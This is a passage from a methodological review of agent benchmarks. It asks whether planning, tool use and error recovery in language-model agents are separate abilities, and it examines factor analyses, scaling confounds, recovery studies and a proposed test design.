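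The choice of models also affected the result. Only 8 of the 29 had been trained to follow instructions. This training correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse next-word prediction (−0.50), which helped separate the two factors. The contrast would probably be weaker among models that have all had this training. The Hull method, which set the number of factors, balances a factor model's fit against the number of factors it uses.

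*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* reports one general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, though Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the study as giving 85%. But the knowledge and reading tests also shared a narrower factor, on which they loaded 0.50 on average. Nine of the 12 scores came from questions in a single exam, MMLU, and the three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. This overlap made the battery unlikely to reveal many distinct abilities.

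The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found partly reflect their use of Kaiser's cut-off to select them. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above that cut-off. But the factors hardly changed when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models or left out one task at a time, and some merged or disappeared when they extracted only six or seven.

These checks show that the pattern is stable in this collection of scores, but they don't establish that it reflects eight abilities. One factor, called social and ethical judgment, has no positive loading above 0.38. The model also assumes the factors are uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across all eight.

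At the other extreme, every benchmark in the analysis of 156 models loaded above 0.76 on the single factor, but with only ten benchmarks, parallel analysis could easily have missed further factors. In the same paper, scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion puzzle, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. This comparison covers at most ten models, so it only suggests that adding a different kind of test could change the number of factors.

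The counts therefore don't show that language models went from having three abilities to eight and then to one. To compare the models, researchers would have to give old and new ones the same tests and apply the same rule to both sets of scores.

### What success rates leave mixed together

None of these analyses tests whether planning, tool use and recovery are separate skills, because none scores each skill separately. Each column in the Harbor table is a success rate on tasks that mostly combine all three, and such scores can produce a single component even when the skills are unrelated. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would make the estimate of that component more precise but would not separate the skills.

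The models in the Harbor runs also differed in ways that success rates don't measure. Shi and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult tasks, more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Gemini models searched the web heavily and sometimes replaced a correct first idea with wrong information they found there. Claude models kept working for about the same number of turns however hard the task was.

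A table with separate columns for planning, tool use and recovery could show these differences. Shi and colleagues have released almost 800,000 recorded runs, which other researchers could score for each skill on identical tasks. But the runs come from only eight models, far too few to tell strongly correlated abilities apart.

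## Whether planning, tool use and recovery are separate abilities

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmatory factor model fitted to planning, tool-use and recovery scores from many agents, which would be the most direct test of whether the three are separate abilities. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have looked for structure within planning, assigned one part of an agent's work to a weaker model, and observed how different models respond to the same error.

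The factor analysis closest to this question is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, which covers 80 models in 50 scaffolds. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in its measures of what agents did at each step. "Planful" agents say what they will do next at almost every step, and "deliberate" agents analyse what they have just seen before acting. These factors describe habits rather than ability, since an agent can announce a bad plan at every step. Planfulness correlated at 0.38 with success, but also at 0.42 with release date, so the link with success may exist only because newer models both announce more plans and are better at the tasks. The study was exploratory, and none of its factors measures recovery.

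### Two dimensions within planning

Huang and colleagues asked whether planning is a single ability. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 logic questions about 13 artificial domains, such as moving parcels between cities. The questions are divided equally among eight subtasks, with 130 in each. Some subtasks concern a single step, such as listing the actions that are possible now or working out what an action changes. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as deciding whether a fact can ever become true or identifying landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every successful plan.

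The models were small and open-weight, from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Depending on the condition, they answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked in an agent scaffold that let them keep notes in files. Huang and colleagues treated each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker and fitted item response models with one to four abilities.

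The preferred statistical model has two abilities and is non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. "Operational reasoning" covers single steps and checking plans, while "structural enumeration" covers reachable facts and landmarks. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of language-model size was associated with an increase of 4.34 in operational reasoning but only 0.07 in structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. If the two-ability model is right, a planning score may combine a skill that grows with language-model size and one that doesn't.

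The statistical case for two abilities is weaker than it looks. The compensatory model in the comparison adds the two abilities without weighting them, so it makes the same predictions for a test-taker with abilities of 2 and 0 as for one with 1 and 1. Because only the sum matters, the model in effect has a single ability and could hardly do better than the one-ability model. Its failure to do so doesn't show whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. A fairer comparison would have used a model that lets each question weight the two abilities differently.

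Huang and colleagues also rely on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises parameters. BIC is k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of parameters, n the sample size and L the likelihood. The Akaike criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln(L), so the two differ by k(ln(n) − 2). For the one-ability model, which has 1,089 parameters, the reported difference between BIC and AIC is 214.8. This implies that n was 9, which is the number of models in the original analysis, according to the paper's appendix. Those models supplied 27 test-takers and about 28,000 answers.

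The BIC result depends on n. The two-ability model reduces −2 ln(L) by about 2,444 and adds 1,089 parameters, so BIC favours it only if n is 9 or less. With n at 27, BIC favours one ability by about 1,145 points. AIC doesn't depend on n and favours two abilities by 266.5 points. Neither criterion is well suited to these models, because Huang and colleagues used priors that pull the estimates towards typical values, which makes the effective number of parameters smaller than the nominal one. BIC may therefore penalise the second ability too heavily.

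The better evidence comes from predicting answers left out of the fitting. The average error (negative log-likelihood) fell from 0.357 with one ability to 0.325 with two, which means the typical probability given to the actual answer rose from about 70% to 72%. Adding third and fourth abilities reduced the error only slightly further, to 0.321 and 0.319. Huang and colleagues give no margin of error for these differences. They also hid answers at random, so the statistical model had usually been fitted to the same language model's answer to the same question under another condition. Predicting the answers of a language model left out entirely would be a harder test.

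One problem with the finding about model size is that some questions were too hard to show much improvement. Models correctly answered only 2.9% of the free-form questions about whether an action could ever become possible. Questions about reachable facts were easier. Qwen3.5-27B got 56.9% of them right with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 28.5% reported overall for that condition, so scores on structural questions probably do rise with size. Under the two-ability model, this rise can be attributed to operational reasoning, because a small language model that lacks it will fail every kind of question. The finding that structural enumeration stays flat as size increases therefore depends partly on the assumption that abilities multiply.

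Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a proven list of the reachable facts in each puzzle, without saying what followed from it. Accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. The estimate of structural enumeration also rose, while operational reasoning showed no clear change. Gemma-4-12B gained about as much. But accuracy on landmark questions hardly moved, and a list of reachable facts would help with questions about reachable facts under almost any theory. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models that are good at structural enumeration also tend to be good at operational reasoning.

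On balance, the held-out predictions give some reason to think that these models differ in more than one way on planning puzzles. This suggests that a test based on checking plans and one based on exploring possibilities could rank the same models differently, even though both would be called planning tests. The puzzles can't show whether planning is separate from recovery, because they involve no tool failures.

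### Replacing one part of an agent

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, found that agents that do well on parts of a task often fail the whole task. This would happen whether planning, tool use and recovery are one ability or several, because a long task gives an agent many chances to fail. An experiment that changes one part at a time gives better evidence of whether the abilities are separate.

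Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, split each turn of an agent among three models. The planning model decides whether to search for tools, use one or finish. The selection model picks the tool, and the execution model fills in the tool's arguments. With Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles, the agent completed 33% of 600 simulated office tasks. They then gave one role at a time to a weaker model.

| Role given to the weaker model | Success with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Success with Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
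|---|---|---|
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |

The paper's text and table give different figures, with the text reporting a drop from 29% to 15% when Haiku plans, but both put the three roles in the same order. Cao and Liu conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. But the gap between planning and execution is only 4 points with Haiku and 2 with Sonnet, and they ran each task once, so the order of planning and execution is less certain than the finding that all three roles matter.

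A planning bottleneck doesn't show that planning is a separate ability, because Haiku may be weaker than Opus at everything and the planning role may simply demand more of whatever Haiku lacks. A crossover, in which one model plans better and another executes better, would be better evidence of separate abilities, but the table has none. Opus does best in every role, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku, as we would expect from a single general ability. However, three models from one developer are a poor sample for finding crossovers.

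Cao and Liu's results also suggest that much of what looks like planning may be knowledge of procedures. They gave single-model agents a written guide to each kind of office work and a list of the relevant tools. Haiku's success rate rose from 14% to 38%, above Opus's 33% without the guide. The tool lists came from the specifications of the test tasks, so a guide written for unfamiliar work would probably help less. Even so, a planning score from these tasks would partly measure whether a model knows how a sales or personnel department works.

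Tool use may divide further, into finding tools and operating them. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested four models on market research and reports that Qwen3-Max was the worst at finding the right tool, with a score of 0.736, although 97.8% of its calls were valid. It concludes that failures to find tools are distinct from failures to operate them. This is closer to a crossover than anything in Cao and Liu's results, but a valid-call rate near 100% leaves little room for models to differ.

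### Knowledge and reasoning in scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed scores, but for only three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Developers have since released much stronger models. The study ran each of the three in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. Its framework, Corral, recorded more than 25,000 runs.

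Corral divides tasks into subtasks for retrieving information, executing procedures, reasoning and validating results. Success within five attempts fell in that order in both scaffolds. Validation was therefore harder than retrieval, but average success rates don't show whether the two draw on different abilities. That depends on whether the models that are best at retrieval are also best at validation.

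Ríos-García and colleagues also wrote separate questions to test the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. They fitted one item response model to the knowledge questions and another to the reasoning questions, then used the ability estimates to predict success on the main tasks. Reasoning accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

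Fitting two models produces two ability estimates whatever the data look like. Testing whether the abilities are separate would require a comparison with a model in which one ability explains the answers to both sets of questions. The data could hardly settle that comparison, because each question has only three answers, one from each language model. The analysis has to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from those three answers, so the results must depend heavily on the priors. The 41.4% is better read as a sign that the reasoning questions predict success well than as evidence that reasoning is distinct from knowledge.

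Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the Corral runs analysed, and changed a belief after a result contradicted it in only 26%. Stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but the overall pattern was similar in all three. Revising a mistaken belief is arguably the core of recovery in scientific work. If every agent is about equally bad at it, the scores will barely vary, and factor analysis will find no recovery factor, however important the skill is.

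### Recovery as a trait or a response to the situation

Several papers present recovery as distinct from ordinary competence. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on business tasks, with and without a fault in which the server carries out an action but its confirmation never arrives. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials without the fault. When the fault occurred, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials they had passed without it. Sah and colleagues call competence and recovery "distinct dimensions", but the gap shows only that the faulted trials were harder. Two models are too few to show whether agents that are more competent also recover better.

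The recovery rate also depended on things outside the model. An agent recovered 40% of the time when its scaffold simply retried a subscription renewal. This rose to 100% when the scaffold attached a key that let the server discard duplicate requests. Both methods always failed on another task, renewing a service agreement.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) comes closer to showing a crossover. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B had high overall accuracy but were relatively poor at switching to a working tool when the one they had tried was unavailable. Similar differences across many models would suggest that recovery is separate from general ability.

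They would still not show that recovery is a stable trait. An agent with a general ability to recover should do well relative to other agents on many kinds of error and in many settings. If its rank changes with the type of error or the wording of a message, its recovery score describes how it responds to the particular situation tested.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, argue that recoverability is "not an artifact of model scale or architecture". They measure efficiency as the success rate discounted for the resources the run uses, and use it to predict regret, the extra loss compared with the best available recovery method. With their settings, predicted regret is 10 × (1 − efficiency), which came within 5% of observed regret for five recovery methods.

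They claim that this relationship holds for models of any size, which is compatible with larger models recovering more often. Recovery rates did rise with size, from 88.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters to 92.4% for one with 12 billion, 94.7% for one with 14 billion and 96.0% for one with 32 billion. The four models differ in more than size, so the rise may have other causes, but these results give no evidence that recovery is independent of scale.

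The law is also less impressive than the close match suggests. Efficiency and regret come from the same runs, and both count failures and costs, so they should largely agree. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu define observed regret relative to the best method they evaluated, so that method should have a regret of zero, yet they report 1.87 for the best method in their comparison. They acknowledge that the shared reference may explain part of the agreement. Their most informative result for agent testing may be the spread between recovery methods, from 38.2% with none to 94.7% with the best, compared with less than 8 points between models.

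The position of an error message in the conversation can affect how an agent recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters responded to failed tool calls. Some calls were worth repeating, some needed a correction, and some could never succeed, so the agent needed to stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues changed where the explanation and advice appeared but kept their content the same.

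The effect can be large. With the ordinary error message, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of the hopeless cases. When the experimenters deleted the failed call and added the explanation and advice to the user's earlier message, it stopped in 2%. When they kept the failed call and put the same text in a new user message, it stopped in 100%. A benchmark could therefore score this model as very good or very bad at stopping when it should, depending on a formatting choice. Without the two affected Llama models, the two arrangements gave nearly identical average results, so the effect depends on the model as well as the situation.

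Woo and colleagues then built the better arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, success with announced faults rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rose from 3% to 43%. The change made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, another fault benchmark. These experiments moved the message and also added advice, so they partly measure how well a model follows advice, but they still show that a model's recovery score can change greatly without any change to the model.

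*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) comes closer to comparing models on equal terms. The researchers collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own and restored the exact situation after each one. Twelve models continued from these points, either with no help or with a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, or advice on repairing it. The best model completed only 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with repair advice.

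Models often corrected an error without completing the recovery, which also required finishing the task, following company policy and telling the user about the mistake. On 18 customer-service errors known to be fixable, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 13 recoveries with repair advice, while Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the errors but completed no recoveries. A run can also succeed at its task without correcting the error. In tasks involving personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

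The errors varied widely in difficulty. Of the 57 that Dokme and colleagues knew to be fixable, there were 12 that no model fixed at any level of help. Such errors can't distinguish between models, and a benchmark with many of them would give almost every model a low score.

How well an agent recovers from one type of error may also poorly predict how well it recovers from another. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from an earlier error were better at recovering from a later one of the same type, but there was only limited evidence that this carried over to other types. The earlier and later errors occurred within the same task, so agents may simply have reused a fix that had just worked. In the same study, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

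*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) indirectly tested the overlap between recovery and planning by comparing reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions replanned more often but noticed fewer failures and recovered no more often. This doesn't show that planning and recovery are separate abilities, because models that replan more often don't necessarily replan better, but it suggests that noticing failures should be scored separately.

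These studies support treating recovery as a set of separate responses until someone shows that they correlate. Models differ in recovery, sometimes by a lot, but there is no evidence yet that a model's ranking stays similar across types of error, levels of help and message formats.

### A direct test

A direct test could use a multitrait-multimethod design, measuring each of planning, tool use and recovery with the same three methods. The resulting nine scores would be enough for a first attempt.

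| Ability | Single step, marked by a program | Whole task, marked by its outcome | Whole task, labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose the next step from a correct record of earlier ones | Complete long tasks with very simple tools | Judge whether the steps suit the goal |
| Tool use | Write the call for a given step | Complete tasks with difficult tools and a supplied plan | Judge the choice of tool and its arguments |
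| Recovery | Choose the next action after a saved error | Repair a saved error in the environment | Judge the response to each error |

To measure recovery, the test should start every agent from the same saved errors, as in Dokme and colleagues' experiment. It should include several types of error and present each error in at least two message formats. Pilot runs could be used to remove errors that every agent fixes or that none fixes. The test should score repairing the error, finishing the task and informing the user separately.

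Before fitting factors, researchers could screen the scores with the three checks that *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* applied to its features. A feature had to give similar results on two halves of the runs from a task (a reliability of at least 0.7), rank models similarly across tasks (an average correlation of at least 0.3), and have at least 10% of its variance between models. Only 79 of the 318 features passed. A recovery score that failed the check across tasks would be poor evidence of a general trait, regardless of which factor model was used.

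Each model should run in the same two or three scaffolds, so that differences between scaffolds aren't mistaken for differences between models. Running 75 models in three scaffolds would give 225 agents, but only about 75 independent ones.

That number could be enough under favourable conditions. Suppose the three abilities correlate at 0.9 and every score has a loading of 0.8, as in the invented battery. By the same power calculation, a test with nine scores would need about 75 independent agents for an 80% chance of rejecting a single factor, compared with roughly 200 for six scores. If noisier scores reduced the loadings to 0.6, the number would rise to about 580. Measuring each agent better may be easier than finding hundreds more models. These figures leave out the effects of shared methods, which would increase the number of agents needed.

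Before collecting the data, the researchers should specify two factor models, one with three correlated abilities and one with a single ability. Both should account in the same way for similarities between scores that share a method. Otherwise, one model could fit better because it captures effects of the scoring method. A model with separate factors for abilities and methods can be difficult to estimate from nine scores. A simpler version allows correlated residuals between scores from the same method.

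Researchers should consider more than overall fit when choosing between the two factor models. They could leave out some language models entirely, estimate both factor models from the rest, and then predict each score of a left-out language model from its other eight. Three separate abilities would have good support if the three-factor model predicted these scores better and the ranges for the correlations between abilities stayed clearly below 1.

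An experiment could then check what the factors mean. Giving agents a guide to office procedures should raise their scores on planning tasks that depend on those procedures, but have little effect on their ability to write a tool call for a given step. Practice with failed tool calls should help agents recover from new types of fault if it builds a general skill, but if it teaches specific responses, it should help mainly with the types they practised.

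*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses 345,667 public runs from 80 models. People could label a sample of these runs for planning, tool use and recovery, which would fill one column of the table. The other two columns would need new runs, because the public runs come from different tasks and few of them start from the same error.

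## How release date, model size and the choice of models shape the factors

The results of a factor analysis depend on which agents are sampled as well as which tests they take. If the sample mixes old and new models, or small and large ones, scores for unrelated skills will rise together and produce a general factor. If all the models are about equally good, closely related skills may look independent. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from language models answering questions, because few agents have enough comparable scores, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

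### Two unrelated skills in two generations

Suppose planning and recovery are uncorrelated within each of two successive generations of models. The two generations contain the same number of models, and each skill has a standard deviation of 1 within each generation. Developers worked on both skills between the generations, so the newer models are better at each by an average of d standard deviations.

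When an analyst pools the generations, each skill has a variance of 1 + d²/4, where d²/4 comes from the gap between the generations. The covariance between the skills is also d²/4 and comes entirely from that gap, so the pooled correlation is d²/(d² + 4). The last column of the table shows how large the first principal component would be with five such skills instead of two.

| Gap between generations (d) | Pooled correlation | First component, five skills |
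|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 84% |

With a gap of 4, five skills that are uncorrelated within each generation produce a first component as large as many in published studies. Parallel analysis would keep that component because the correlations are real. The generations needn't be the same size, since a gap of 4 would still give a correlation of 0.59 if only one model in ten were old.

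Pooling generations can even hide a trade-off in which models good at planning tend to be bad at recovery. If the two skills correlated at −0.5 within each of two generations, but the newer generation averaged 4 within-generation standard deviations higher on both, the pooled correlation would be 0.7. The same would happen if the two groups were small and large models from the same year.

### How much of the general factor is model size

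Kearns tested whether model size explains the general factor in the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores cover 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles such as spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

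The subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve predicting each subtask's score from the logarithm of the parameter count, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average fell to 0.48. Model size therefore explains some, but not most, of the agreement between subtasks.

A rough calculation also suggests that size alone doesn't explain the correlations between subtasks. If size were the only thing the subtasks shared, the correlation between two of them would be the product of their correlations with size. An average correlation of 0.64 would then require size to explain about 64% of the variance in a typical subtask, but it explained between 12% and 52%. Parameter count leaves out how much data a model was trained on, though, so a better measure of scale might explain more.

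Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. In an ordinary five-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between language models on that factor. Kearns compared this with a "structured capabilities model", which lets each factor depend on the logarithm of model size and transforms the scores so that the factors have an S-shaped effect on accuracy, with guessing taken into account. This model had three main factors instead of a single dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

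Transforming the scores was enough to split the dominant factor, even without the size term. When Kearns fitted a version with transformed scores and no information about size, its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved the Akaike criterion by about 3,300 points, which is good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but size would help whether or not there is a general ability.

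Kearns's predictions of withheld subtasks are further evidence against reading the factors as a proxy for model size. Predictions from size alone were worse than predictions from the factors on all 19 subtasks, with about three times the average squared error. Scores on other subtasks evidently contain a lot of information about a model that its size doesn't.

Other estimates of the link with model size are similar or lower. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size, so size accounted for about 49% of the variance in that factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, size accounted for 25% of the variance in the general factor.

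Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard as Kearns but used all six of its benchmarks. They estimated how each factor in their bifactor model changes with size, after allowing for how developers tuned the models and who submitted them. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. Of the six benchmark-specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and problem solving, rose much with size (0.52). The factor for following instructions depended mostly on tuning.

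Hardy and colleagues also calculated how stable the link with size is, using β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the average slope and τ² is the variance of the slope around that average. The result was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. The 0.97 means that the estimated slope hardly changed, not that size explains 97% of the general factor. The two figures also cover different sources of instability, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge. About half of the instability in the slope for ordinary benchmark scores involves differences between benchmarks, and leaving those out would raise 0.53 to about 0.70.

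Hardy and colleagues report how much of the variance in benchmark scores, not in the general factor, is explained by model size. The average effect of size accounts for 13.5% of the variance in scores, or 26% after setting aside differences in benchmark difficulty. Including variation in this effect between benchmarks, developers and types of model brings the total to 40%.

Unlike Kearns, they conclude that the general factor is real. The two studies largely agree on the data, and both find a factor that rises with model size, but they disagree about whether size is only being mistaken for a general ability or actually produces one.

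### What release date adds, and whether the factor is shrinking

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined release date in a much smaller set of scores. The set covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

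Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time. Release date alone explained 47% of the variance in scores for school arithmetic, the lowest share, and 72% for science, the highest. If release date explained 60% of the variance in every benchmark and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, they would correlate at 0.6 and the first component would explain 68% of the total variance. Progress over time could therefore produce most of what looks like general ability in these data.

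Release date doesn't explain all of the correlation between scores. After Krakauer subtracted the release-date trend, all ten correlations were still positive and the first component explained 77% of the variance. The average correlation implied by the first component's share of the variance fell from about 0.87 to 0.71. Model size could still explain part of the remaining correlation, because developers often release small and large models at the same time. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, so adjusting for size as well would have been difficult.

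The adjusted correlation was 0.90 between school arithmetic and coding and 0.86 between competition mathematics and science, but only 0.47 between school arithmetic and science. Parallel analysis still kept a single component, but with so few benchmarks we should expect that even if there were two related abilities.

Krakauer makes a bolder claim, that the general factor has weakened as developers specialised. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the difference, because the models within each period were released close together. But the first period lasted about a year, and competition mathematics scores were rising by 34 points a year on average, so progress over time probably accounts for part of the 92%.

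The samples are also tiny, with only seven models in each group. The two shares imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference that large would be less than one standard error with groups this small. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the error only a little, because all ten come from the same models.

The further drop to 64%, on four of the benchmarks, is based on only four models, released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer calls this result suggestive, but even that seems too strong, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average.

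Once the general factor is removed, seven of the ten correlations become negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Krakauer reports this as models trading one skill against another, but it is mostly a result of arithmetic. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores then add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, even if the original scores were random. The pairs that stayed positive, such as mathematics and science at 0.59, are more informative.

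### When an adjustment removes the ability itself

A good objection to all these adjustments is that newer and larger models may really be better at everything, in which case their scores rise together because their general ability has risen. Size would then be a cause of that ability, so subtracting the effect of size would also remove much of the ability.

For comparison, children's vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate strongly in a group aged 6 to 12, but much less among children of the same age. Researchers who adjust for age are asking only whether children who are ahead of their age group in one subject also tend to be ahead in the other. Their results don't show that the older children's advantage was an illusion.

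Whether to adjust for release date and model size depends on what someone wants to know about agents. A company choosing between agents of very different ages and sizes can use the unadjusted correlation, because it describes the agents on offer. An agent that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on another, whatever the reason. Someone asking whether planning and recovery are separate abilities needs to know whether, among otherwise similar models, those that plan better also tend to recover better. The unadjusted correlation can't show this.

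Adjusting correlations for release date and size introduces its own bias. Models of the same age and size differ less in ability, but their scores are just as noisy, so noise makes up more of the remaining variation. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.5 within each of two equally large generations, and each score contains as much noise as true variation within a generation. The observed correlation within a generation would be 0.25. If the generations were 4 standard deviations of true ability apart on both skills, the correlation in the pooled data would be 0.75. Neither is the correct 0.5, so the analyst would need to estimate the noise, for example by running each agent several times on each task.

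Epoch AI offers two explanations for why skills correlate. Models may have a single underlying ability, or developers may improve separate abilities together. No adjustment can decide between these explanations by itself. A single ability would normally make the skills correlate within each generation of models as well as across generations, but the same pattern would appear if some developers invested more than others in all the separate abilities.

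Training models of several sizes on identical data and comparing their profiles would be more informative. With existing models, researchers can at least report the correlations with and without adjustment, as Krakauer does and as Zhu does for release date. A factor that appears only in the unadjusted scores may just reflect that models have improved over time.

### When the models are too similar

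A narrow sample of models, by contrast, weakens the correlations between tests. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and found only weak correlations. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, the knowledge test, but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The paper concludes that general benchmarks don't reflect agent ability.

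The six models give little support for such a broad conclusion. Models within two points of each other on MMLU differ so little in knowledge that its correlations with other measures will tend to be weak. If knowledge and agent success correlate at 0.8 across all models, the standard formula for a restricted range gives a correlation of only 0.26 among models with a fifth of the full spread in knowledge. With six models, the measured correlation could easily be zero or negative.

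The comparison shows that MMLU can't rank these particular models as agents. This is a problem for a developer choosing which of several good models to build on. Qin and colleagues set out to solve it with a test for base models, which haven't yet had the training that lets them follow instructions and work as agents. The knowledge scores come from the base versions and the software scores from the finished ones, so differences in later training also weaken the correlation.

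The published results for APTBench show how much a few models can change a correlation. In the benchmark's software setup tasks, one score measures how often a model picks the right overall plan, and another measures how often it writes the next command exactly. These two scores correlate at 0.91 across the 14 base models, but at only 0.50 without the three models that have fewer than 4 billion parameters. With 11 models left, the standard error is about 0.24, so the two scores could be closely related or barely related among the larger models.

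Choosing models for their success creates a different bias. If planning and recovery were unrelated and a leaderboard listed only the agents whose average on the two was above the median, the skills would correlate at −0.47 among the listed agents. An agent that is bad at planning gets onto the list only if it is good at recovery, so the two skills appear to trade off. Kearns raises a related concern about language models in general, that companies may release only those that do well in internal tests.

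### Few models, many tasks and shared parents

Standard methods for factor analysis and item response models come from testing people. A typical study of this kind has hundreds or thousands of people, a few dozen questions, and abilities that roughly follow a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks tend to have fewer respondents, far more questions, and a distribution of abilities that may be skewed or clustered, or have several peaks. They examine how these differences threaten the reliability of item response models.

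The number of models limits how well anyone can estimate a task's properties. Even if the analyst already knew every agent's ability, the standard error of a task's difficulty would be at least 2/√n, where n is the number of agents that attempt the task once. With 16 agents, this minimum is 0.5, on a scale where one unit changes the chance of success from 50% to 73%. With the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by its own account the largest psychometric analysis of safety tests for language models, it is 0.14. Estimates of discrimination are usually worse. Adding tasks improves the estimate of each agent's ability but not the estimates of any one task's properties.

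Clustering matters because many item response programs assume that ability follows a bell curve. In the two-generation example, a gap of 4 produces two separate peaks in ability, with few models in between. Tasks whose difficulty falls between the peaks would separate the generations perfectly but measure almost none of the differences within them. An analyst might mistake these tasks for the best in the benchmark.

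Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are also variants of a small number of base models, as Hardy and colleagues note. Some have had extra training, some combine the weights of several models, and some are compressed copies. Their coarsest classification puts the 4,281 models into 54 families, an average of about 79 per family.

Related models add less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose two scores are unrelated, and half the variance in each comes from differences between families. For families of equal size m, a standard approximation is that n models estimate the correlation about as precisely as n/(1 + 0.25(m − 1)) independent ones. For the leaderboard's 4,281 models, that gives about 210. Treating all 4,281 as independent would make the margin of error more than four times too small, and if the families were unequal in size, it would be understated even more.

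Researchers can reduce the dependence between related models by dropping close relatives, as *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* did when it kept 591 of 3,862 models. They can also keep every model and estimate the effect of shared origins, as Hardy and colleagues did for the accounts that submitted the models. Neither approach makes the models fully independent. Krakauer points out that language models from different developers learn from overlapping internet text, which could make their scores correlate even if the models share no mechanism.

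The same problem affects the direct test of planning, tool use and recovery, which would need about 75 independent agents under favourable conditions. If the models came in families of five, again with half of the variance between families, 75 models would provide only as much information as about 38 independent ones. The test would then need about 150 models from 30 families.

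## How much of an agent's score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

Each row of an agent score matrix describes a language model running in a scaffold, and two rows can differ because of either one. A factor labeled "recovery" might therefore come from a retry loop in some scaffolds rather than from the models' abilities.

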